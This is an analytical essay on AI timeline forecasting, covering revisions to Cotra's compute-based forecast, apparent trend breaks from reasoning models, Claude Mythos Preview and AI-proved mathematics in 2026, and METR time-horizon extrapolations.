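Adding this feedback moved Cotra's median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. It can't explain why AI outran the forecast between 2020 and 2025, because by Alexander's account AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. Alexander writes that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030. That leaves out half of what Crox did. The interactive version of the model had originally given about 2040, and he changed two things:

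| Change to the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The second change cut the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, counted from 2022, and could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's curve, full automation would then take about 5.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute. His evidence for the 2.5% includes tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in which the best models of the time did about as well as human researchers given four hours. He grants that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data and that using 0.25% or 15% instead would change the results substantially.

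Crox also allowed for growth to slow down, so his date of about 2030 is an average of three scenarios. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, 2026 in the aggressive one and 2035 in the conservative one. Crox says that Epoch AI's measurements explain about half of the change in date. The other half comes from a guess about what AI could do in 2024.

Davidson's model is also of little use for predicting whether there will be a jump, because the user sets the jump's size. In Crox's central scenario, effective compute rises by ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, which is a sharp change of slope. But the curve linking compute to automation is smooth by assumption. Crox points out that the model can represent a sudden takeoff if the user shrinks the gap between 1% and 100% automation to a single order of magnitude of effective compute, which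 takes about eleven months to cross at 12× growth a year.

### Cotra changes her mind

Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, before most of this data existed. She raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

The most important reason was that she lowered the bar for what a model would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because faster AI progress would soon produce models that could do the rest. In her simplified example, if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that speed up their work tenfold would cut that to about one year.

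This also weakened her case for long training horizons, which rested on the need for a model that learns new skills as efficiently as a person. She still hadn't seen anyone train such a model cheaply. But a model that writes code wouldn't need that ability, since it could learn from a great deal of code and do tasks similar to those it had seen in training. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with an effective horizon of about one second.

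She also cited the tenfold correction to her starting price, faster progress than forecasters had expected on some benchmarks, and deep learning not having "hit a wall". She did not list a higher rate of algorithmic progress among her reasons. A commenter asked whether she still assumed that algorithms became twice as efficient every 2.5 years when newer data suggested every year. She acknowledged that she had put little thought into her trendlines and that a better model would tie progress to research spending, as Davidson's later did. She therefore moved towards today's dates for reasons mostly unrelated to algorithmic progress, the input that turned out to be furthest off.

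Cotra acknowledged that she had a reason to change her forecast too little, because a large change would make people doubt her earlier judgement. She was also under pressure to shorten her timelines, since most of her friends believed in short ones and she had constantly heard that hers were too long. She couldn't tell how much either pressure had affected the change she made.

In 2020 Cotra gave an 8% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by the end of 2030. By 2026 she was working at METR and forecasting from what models could do. In January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research before the end of the year. Within weeks she wrote on the same blog, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

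### Did the anchors pass or fail?

Alexander argues that METR's time horizons, which measure what finished models can do, have ruled out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and they aren't AGI. But Cotra's horizon is about feedback during training. A language model gets feedback on every token and may still be able to finish a job that takes a person several hours. If a model trained mostly on short examples can do long tasks, that counts in favour of the short-horizon anchor.

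The anchor puts the training requirement at about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Five years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year would make Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP equivalent to about 10²⁹, a hundredth of that amount, so the anchor is still untested. The lifetime anchor has done worse, because 10²⁹ is about ten times its adjusted median of 10²⁸ and Grok 4 did not transform the economy. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

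Alexander's claim that the choice of anchor hardly affects the median forecast is better supported. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the medium-horizon anchor gives nearly the same median.

### Scoring the critics

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Cotra's dates were too late, and nearly all the evidence since then supports him. This was a single prediction with two possible answers, and Cotra herself had put the chance of affordable compute by 2050 at 47%. Still, he disagreed with her report when it was the standard reference.

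Yudkowsky's reasons held up less well. He expected researchers to find an approach that needs less compute and doesn't fit a trend of gradual algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten finds no such shift as of 2026 and considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to qualify. Alexander defends Yudkowsky by recasting his argument as a claim that AGI will come before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeds early or because something replaces it. The first possibility seems to be happening, but Yudkowsky had doubted it.

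Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-style models would level off near GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Crox. Grok 4 took about 17 times as much, and models have kept improving. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the newest models are no longer purely GPT-style because they owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, but they still begin as networks that learn to predict text. He also did not expect much from mixture-of-experts designs, which researchers have since found to cut the compute needed by at least half. Both predictions look wrong, the one about mixture-of-experts more clearly.

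The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, would continue. This poorly explains the dates that matter now, because cheaper chips supply only 0.12 of the 0.42 orders of magnitude gained each year in the simplified calculation. Nostalgebraist also said in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers and that she had spent her time on the wrong inputs. This was the best criticism of the report, though it didn't show whether her rate of algorithmic progress was too fast or too slow.

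Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also concluded that her model was overconfident because she gave a range for the compute requirement but single values for the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress.

A hypothetical example shows how Cotra's single values excluded early dates. Suppose a forecaster had given 1.3× a year a 60% chance of being the right rate for algorithmic progress, 1.7× a 30% chance and 3× a 10% chance. With Cotra's other trends unchanged, the medium-horizon requirement would be met in about 2044, 2039 and 2032 respectively. The median stays at 2044, but this anchor now gives 2032 a 10% chance instead of none. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. When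 she tested algorithmic progress for Filan, she removed it, which makes the dates later.

Of the three critiques, Hobbhahn's held up best. He named the right input and the right direction, and identified a flaw in the method that anyone could have fixed in 2020 without knowing the future.

### Does a corrected date vindicate the method?

Alexander takes the episode as good news for forecasting. Progress since 2020 has come largely from bigger training runs and from algorithms that forecasters can count as extra compute, and replacing one or two of the forecast's inputs with measured values gives a date that would have looked remarkable in 2020. But he also warns that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project".

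The discussion of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* includes a harsher view: an estimate with so many caveats may be useful in private but should not have been published. The person who argued this had to estimate in 2015 how big the market for carbon-fibre car parts would be in 2025, and persuaded their bosses that no available number would help with any decision. Cotra's case differs in that she published her spreadsheet and said which inputs she had barely researched, so other people could find the mistake and correct it, though someone who read only the median would have been badly misled.

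The larger problem is that the corrected date is checked against other people's forecasts. Alexander says that 2030 fits "the current vibes", but some of those forecasts are related. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that both Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch AI took their compute requirement from Cotra's method, so agreement among them is weak evidence. A forecaster who already knows which answer people find plausible will also find it easier to stop adjusting the model once it produces that answer.

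The corrections to the growth rates are better evidence, because Epoch AI measured the rates without reference to any AGI date. They show that Cotra was right to treat compute and algorithms as trends but wrong about how fast one of them was growing. They also show that a compute forecast can miss by well over a decade without any jump in the trend, which is a different failure from the one Yudkowsky warned about. They don't show that 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or 2 × 10³², is the right requirement, since nobody has trained a model with either amount of effective compute.

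Crox did set some nearer milestones. In his central scenario, AI can do at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. Those dates are soon enough to test his forecast, but forecasters would first have to agree on how to measure the share of research that AI can do.

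## Did AI progress leave its trend between 2024 and 2026?

Crox's milestones assume that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. Three events since 2024 looked to many people like breaks from that trend: the arrival of reasoning models, a model that Anthropic thought too good at hacking to release, and a run of famous mathematical proofs in 2026.

### Two lines instead of one

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), checked whether progress had sped up on four measures:

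- its own index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that combines several maths tests
- WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others, which could differ in height and slope. The rest included a line with one bend, several curves that steepen over time, and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a definite date.

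A more flexible curve usually fits old data better, so the researchers judged the curves on later data. They fitted each curve to the AI models released up to some date, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. They also left out some models to see whether a different curve did best.

The pair of lines predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

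Epoch AI fitted two lines to its index in September 2026, and the size of the break can be calculated from them. The old line rises 6.4 points a year.

| Record model | Release | Score | Old line | Lead over old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 8 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 (extended) | 35 months |

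AI Impacts requires a jump to be worth at least ten years of progress, and o1-mini's was worth only eight months. Its score was also within the old trend line's 90% range for the next record, which ran up to 137.7. The change in slope matters much more, because on the old line a model as good as Claude Fable 5 would have arrived in about May 2029.

The date of the break is less certain than the table suggests. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and the change in time horizons to October 2024. The two-line curve also depends on a label, "reasoning model", that nobody could have used in 2023. The test shows that the new line kept predicting well once it had started, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the new line in advance.

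It is also unclear how general the speed-up was. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can reliably check the answers. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for that setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in that trend.

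Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does, so whether progress is accelerating depends on the measure. This is a good reason not to read much into the curve of any one index. It matters less when comparing two groups of models on the same index, although a ten-point gain at the top of the scale might still mean more or less than one at the bottom.

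### Does the break disappear if you count all the compute?

Within the same few months, developers started using much more reinforcement learning, models began writing out long chains of reasoning, and each answer took far more compute. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes.

The usual chart of training compute doesn't show most of this. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer spends 1% of a model's training compute on reinforcement learning. Making that part ten times larger raises the total by only 9%, so the model could improve a lot while the compute trend barely moved. Making it ten times larger again raises the new total by 83%, which would be expensive. The chart also leaves out the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

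More thinking time may explain most of the initial gain. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes more than two thirds of it to this. If the same share applied to the 4.7-point gap between Epoch AI's two lines in September 2024, only about 1.6 points, or three months of progress at the old rate, would remain unexplained. On this account the gain was a one-off, because the world doesn't have enough chips for models to spend ten or a hundred times longer on ordinary questions. Analysts therefore came to expect slower progress.

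Early in 2026, a commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* made a similar argument about training. The commenter said reinforcement learning had been easy to scale up but now used a significant share of compute, so developers could not easily scale it up tenfold or a hundredfold again.

Both arguments are sensible, but the slowdown had not appeared on the index by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored half a point above the line for reasoning models, 21 months after that line began. It still held the record when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September, and the line had by then risen to about 165. The record was still within the expected range around the line, and a three-month pause is too short to settle the question.

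Counting all the compute probably removes part of the jump in level, but it would not have made the break predictable. Cotra's formula counts the compute for training and leaves out the compute a finished model uses on each answer. Even a forecaster who had included it would have needed to know in 2023 that developers were about to find a way to turn long thinking into better answers. Some people did know something similar. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, researchers inside the labs could already see that the next generation of AI models would have no trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" when existing models were still getting it wrong.

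Astral Codex Ten considers reasoning models too small a change to count as a paradigm shift, and reinforcement learning is much older than they are. Yet the change made the index rise more than twice as fast while training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. A forecaster who watched only compute would have missed this speedup, even though it didn't require a new paradigm.

### Claude Mythos Preview

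On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic described it as a leap in finding software flaws and in building attacks that use them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence for each skill.

There was good evidence on models' ability to build cyberattacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, reached a score that the line would not reach until about seven months later, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was about three months ahead of the line.

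Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. They were partly right, because some early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that scored close to GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to separate the best models.

It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws, because scores on benchmarks for that skill were already near the maximum. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed each month. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the June count at about 1,500, more than three and a half times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview.

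These numbers depend on spending as well as the model's skill. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and nobody knows how many an older model would have found on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. That suggests the older tools had left little to find there, but it is one case.

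The departure from trend was large in one skill but small on average, as one would expect if separate skills improve unevenly around a steady mean. Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, came out in June almost exactly on Epoch AI's general trend. If Anthropic had released a model with that score on 7 April, it would have been three points above the trend line, or about two and a half months early, but still inside the 90% range.

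Compute may account for much of it. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* describes Mythos as the first of a new group of models trained on the next generation of chips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks the model was on trend given its larger size and the time since earlier models. He adds that being able to build larger models again was effectively a break of its own. A developer that gets a new generation of chips first can run ahead of a smooth trend for some months until others catch up.

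In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. That fits an advance of seven months on a steep trend. The public reacted more strongly than a seven-month advance would explain because the trend had reached a level at which cyber capabilities became dangerous. A forecaster could have expected that level within about a year without expecting a jump.

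### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the most dramatic of the three cases. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem posed by Paul Erdős. By August OpenAI's Astra had solved ten more open problems, using tokens worth roughly $2,000. The larger results followed within three months:

- On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. This was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.
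- On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts at once. They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.
- Later in October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems.
- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

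The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the newspaper that he had never expected to see even quasi-Riemann proved in his lifetime.

No published trend in compute or benchmark scores appears to have predicted when a result of this kind would come. Epoch AI came closest in January 2026, when it wrote in *FrontierMath* that AI would probably "soon" solve problems that no person had solved, but it gave no date. It was introducing a new benchmark of unsolved problems, which had no past scores to extend. Most other benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. A forecaster can extend the trend in scores on those questions, but can't place the Riemann hypothesis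 on the same scale, because nobody knew how hard it was until someone proved it.

People had forecast dates, though, and most were far too late. In November 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus showed several relevant estimates beside the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), to which its users gave a 38% chance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, collected others from the weeks before the proof.

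| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | early 2025 | a Millennium problem in perhaps a year and a half | about two months too early |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | next Millennium problem in September 2031 | five years too late |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Riemann in December 2059 | 33 years too late |
| Alex Wissner-Gross, podcaster | December 2025 | AI solves one in 2026, probably Navier–Stokes | correct |
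| Terence Tao, mathematician | October 2026 | Riemann in "maybe 2050" | about 23 years too late |
| Metaculus | November 2026 | Riemann in about 2035 | about eight years too late |

Metaculus's forecast date for the Riemann hypothesis moved 24 years closer in twelve months but was still wrong by most of a decade. Only 21 people had contributed to the 2059 estimate, but better-organised panels were cautious too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) asked 339 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to. Their median answer was 60% by 2040 and about 20% by 2030. The 2030 median was also about 20% for a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. After the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to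 Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Some of this caution came from the rules for resolving the questions. The superforecaster Dan Mayland explained his answers to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does, which takes at least two years from publication. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, and he will almost certainly score well on that answer even though OpenAI published its proof in 2026. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median in November 2025 was June 2035, according to the list beside isinlor's question. Such rules can explain an error of two or three years, but not one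 of 33 years.

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, and said Hassabis's remark influenced his answer most. He had to decide whether Hassabis, as the head of an AI company, was exaggerating, and he thought other forecasters might have missed the remark or discounted it. *Assessing the Moonshots 2026 Predictions* (Frey, 2025) gave Wissner-Gross's prediction a 15% chance. The people who turned out to be right relied on knowledge of the field, and in Hassabis's case of his own company's work, rather than on a curve.

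Mathematicians also had a good idea of which problem would be solved first. Martin Hairer told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone agreed it would be Navier–Stokes, and human researchers were already getting close to a solution. Mathematicians had no such agreement about the Riemann hypothesis. In July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said that a proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Litt reasoned that Olympiad problems take people about an hour and a half, while good research takes months or years. In December 2024, he had also accepted an even-odds bet that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. He lost the bet when a proof came six weeks before the deadline.

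In July 2026, one social media user wrote that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved on 21 November, which turned out to be the day the groups confirmed the proof. The match is weak evidence of foresight, because the same whimsical post also has an AI overturning Gödel's theorems the following February.

### A jump in skill or in effort?

A proof either works or fails, so a steady gain in mathematical skill could suddenly produce a number of famous results. The results also depend on how hard people try to get them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two models that were already public proved one of the same results in ordinary chat sessions after Astra solved its ten problems. They could probably have done it earlier if someone had asked.

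OpenAI's Noam Brown said at the time that the company had tried other major problems without success, including the Millennium problems, but had not spent much on each and could push the compute much further. On 28 August it did. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that around 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes and solved it within 88 hours. That is up to

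10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

or about a hundred years of work for one agent. The company knew roughly how good its unreleased model was and could choose when to spend that much. Outsiders knew neither.

The October results took much less. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of about three hours of compute for each solution it found. In December 2025, Terence Tao told Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them famous. He was right about the pattern, but it came perhaps a couple of years sooner than he expected. Ten months later he still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in about 2050, so predicting a wave of results didn't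 tell him how major the solved problems would be.

Traders reacted to the Riemann proof by raising the prediction-market probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but that the rise was an overreaction. Neither these traders nor the forecasters who had put the Riemann proof in 2059 had a trend to extrapolate.

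## Do forecasts from measured performance do better than forecasts from computing power?

Nobody had a scale for measuring how hard the Riemann hypothesis is, but in March 2025 METR built one for programming tasks, based on how long each task takes a person. A forecaster who extrapolates AI progress on this scale doesn't have to estimate how much computation a brain does, but does have to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before it changes the world.

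### Timing people, then testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. For most tasks, METR recorded how long skilled professionals' successful attempts took. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves.

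Each model then tried every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The model may finish much sooner than the person.

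The horizon at 80% success was about a fifth as long as the horizon at 50%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simpler rule, in which the chance of failing is the same for each minute the task would take a person. Under that rule, the same model would complete only 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. The choice of curve matters most for long tasks, where METR has the least data.

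The table shows the record. METR (2026) re-estimated the figures for 2023 to 2025 with a revised set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
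| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

### How far a 2025 extrapolation missed

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Start with one hour in March 2025 and extend that trend for 20 months, to November 2026:

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7.2 hours

The best public models had reached up to 27 hours. The old trend would have reached that level after 33 months, in December 2027, so the forecast was 13 months behind after only 20 months. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

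Some of the forecast error may come from METR's January 2026 task revision, which added 73 tasks and dropped 15. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time of the measured horizon since 2023 from 165 days to 131. It cut one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. But even on the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so the speed-up doesn't depend on the revision.

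Cotra came closer by hedging between the two rates. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Planned Obsolescence explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case the recent pace continued. Claude Opus 4.6 soon led her to think her forecast was too low, but the November figure is close to her median if the new tasks are comparable with the old ones.

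Kwa and colleagues had also forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, with a central estimate of mid-2029. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, which would take until about September 2027 at the new rate and mid-2028 at the old one.

### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, used METR's trend for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of a very fast takeoff. The basic sum has the same form as the compute crossing. If h₀ is today's horizon, H the horizon that AI needs and d the doubling time, the wait is

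T = d × log₂(H / h₀)

H plays the same role as the compute requirement in Cotra's forecast, and nobody has measured it either. But H has a narrower plausible range. It runs from a month of work to a forty-year career, a factor of about 480, whereas Cotra's range for compute covered 22 orders of magnitude. A factor of 480 is about nine doublings, which take 32 months at the new rate.

The harder choice is the shape of the curve. The *AI 2027* forecasters gave a little under half their probability to growth that was faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Suppose AI needs a one-year horizon, 2,000 working hours, and that it starts at one hour in March 2025:

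| Assumed growth | Date of a one-year horizon |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | August 2031 |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | April 2029 |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | October 2027 |

On the last curve, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

The blogger titotal criticized this choice in June 2025, arguing that the curve largely determined the answer. A simple calculation supports this. If the starting horizon had been one second instead of one hour, a one-year horizon would arrive 53 months later with steady 4.5-month doublings, but only ten months later with shrinking doublings. With shrinking doublings, then, the date hardly depends on how good today's models are. titotal also saw no good evidence for the 10% figure and thought the curve fitted METR's past data poorly.

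Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, acknowledged that titotal had found some real mistakes, and he paid a $500 bounty for them. He didn't accept that they overturned the main conclusion that superhuman programming by 2027 was a serious possibility, and he challenged critics to build something better.

Kwa and colleagues also argue that the curve must steepen. An AGI that could do any task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point before AGI. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the steepening began at one hour, or how sharp it is. On the evidence of 2025, titotal was right to doubt it. A commenter on tdo's (2025) *tdko's Shortform* noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 reached five hours in November, but only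 at 50% success.

A year later, the shape of the trend is still uncertain. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a steady doubling time of 4.5 months gives 22 hours in November 2026, while a shrinking doubling time gives 48. METR measured 27 hours, which is closer to the steady forecast.

### Three revisions in a year

The group published its next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in December 2025. It mainly forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The model uses METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, so it combines the two kinds of forecast. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous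 model did, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point.

Then the forecast dates moved earlier. Over the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's latest update, on 10 November, reported its writers' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. That milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, yet its forecast date is earlier than Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median.

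A longer horizon was not the main reason for the November change. Five days earlier, METR had published a study of AI development at Anthropic, where four of its researchers spent 11 weeks. They concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Their estimates ranged from about 1.3 to three times, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also worried that some people were overreacting.

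So these forecasts from performance can swing by two years in twelve months, and the latest swing rests on evidence that outsiders can't check.

### Does the graph measure real work?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He considers the tasks unrealistic because a computer marks the answers and the model rarely has to deal with other people or ration a limited resource. He also says that the group of people METR timed was small and biased.

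Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this by scoring their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a vague goal. Each extra point cut the success rate by about eight percentage points. Their tasks averaged 3.2 points, whereas writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. Yet success rose equally fast on messier and tidier tasks. A model's horizon could also be very different depending on whom METR timed, because contractors took five to 18 times as long on METR's own code as the engineers who maintained it.

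Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Both points are true, but the horizon at 80% success has doubled about as fast as the horizon at 50%, at least up to 2025.

The measurements have also got worse as models improved. By January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than a year of progress at the current pace. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that METR's time horizon chart might soon be obsolete. METR's new tasks were partly a response to these problems, and some of them require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed tests for METR's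 researchers to use, the researchers found none of the tests useful.

The best evidence against reading the horizon literally comes from inside a developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

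Fitting METR's curve to these few points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. METR's figure of 27 hours is about twelve times the October estimate. Naam argues from similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous extrapolations badly overstate what AI can do, by a growing margin.

The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap between benchmark and real-work performance is constant. A fixed factor of twelve is 3.6 doublings, which delays every milestone by about 13 months at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. If real work improves more slowly than the benchmark, the delay keeps growing. The rough fit to OpenAI's figures implies a doubling every five months, which is slower than METR's rate but faster than the seven months estimated in 2025. That fit covers only two dates and two groups of tasks, too little data to show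 whether the gap is constant.

### A compute requirement without a brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, also starts from measured performance, but it uses prediction error. They imagine a judge who reads a text and must decide whether a model or a human expert wrote it. If nobody could tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model could presumably do the thinking that goes into them.

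Each token gives the judge a little evidence. For an ideal judge, the average amount per token equals the model's error above the floor, L(C) − L∞ in the scaling law. Going from even odds to 90% certainty takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence, so the judge needs

K = 2.2 / (L(C) − L∞) tokens

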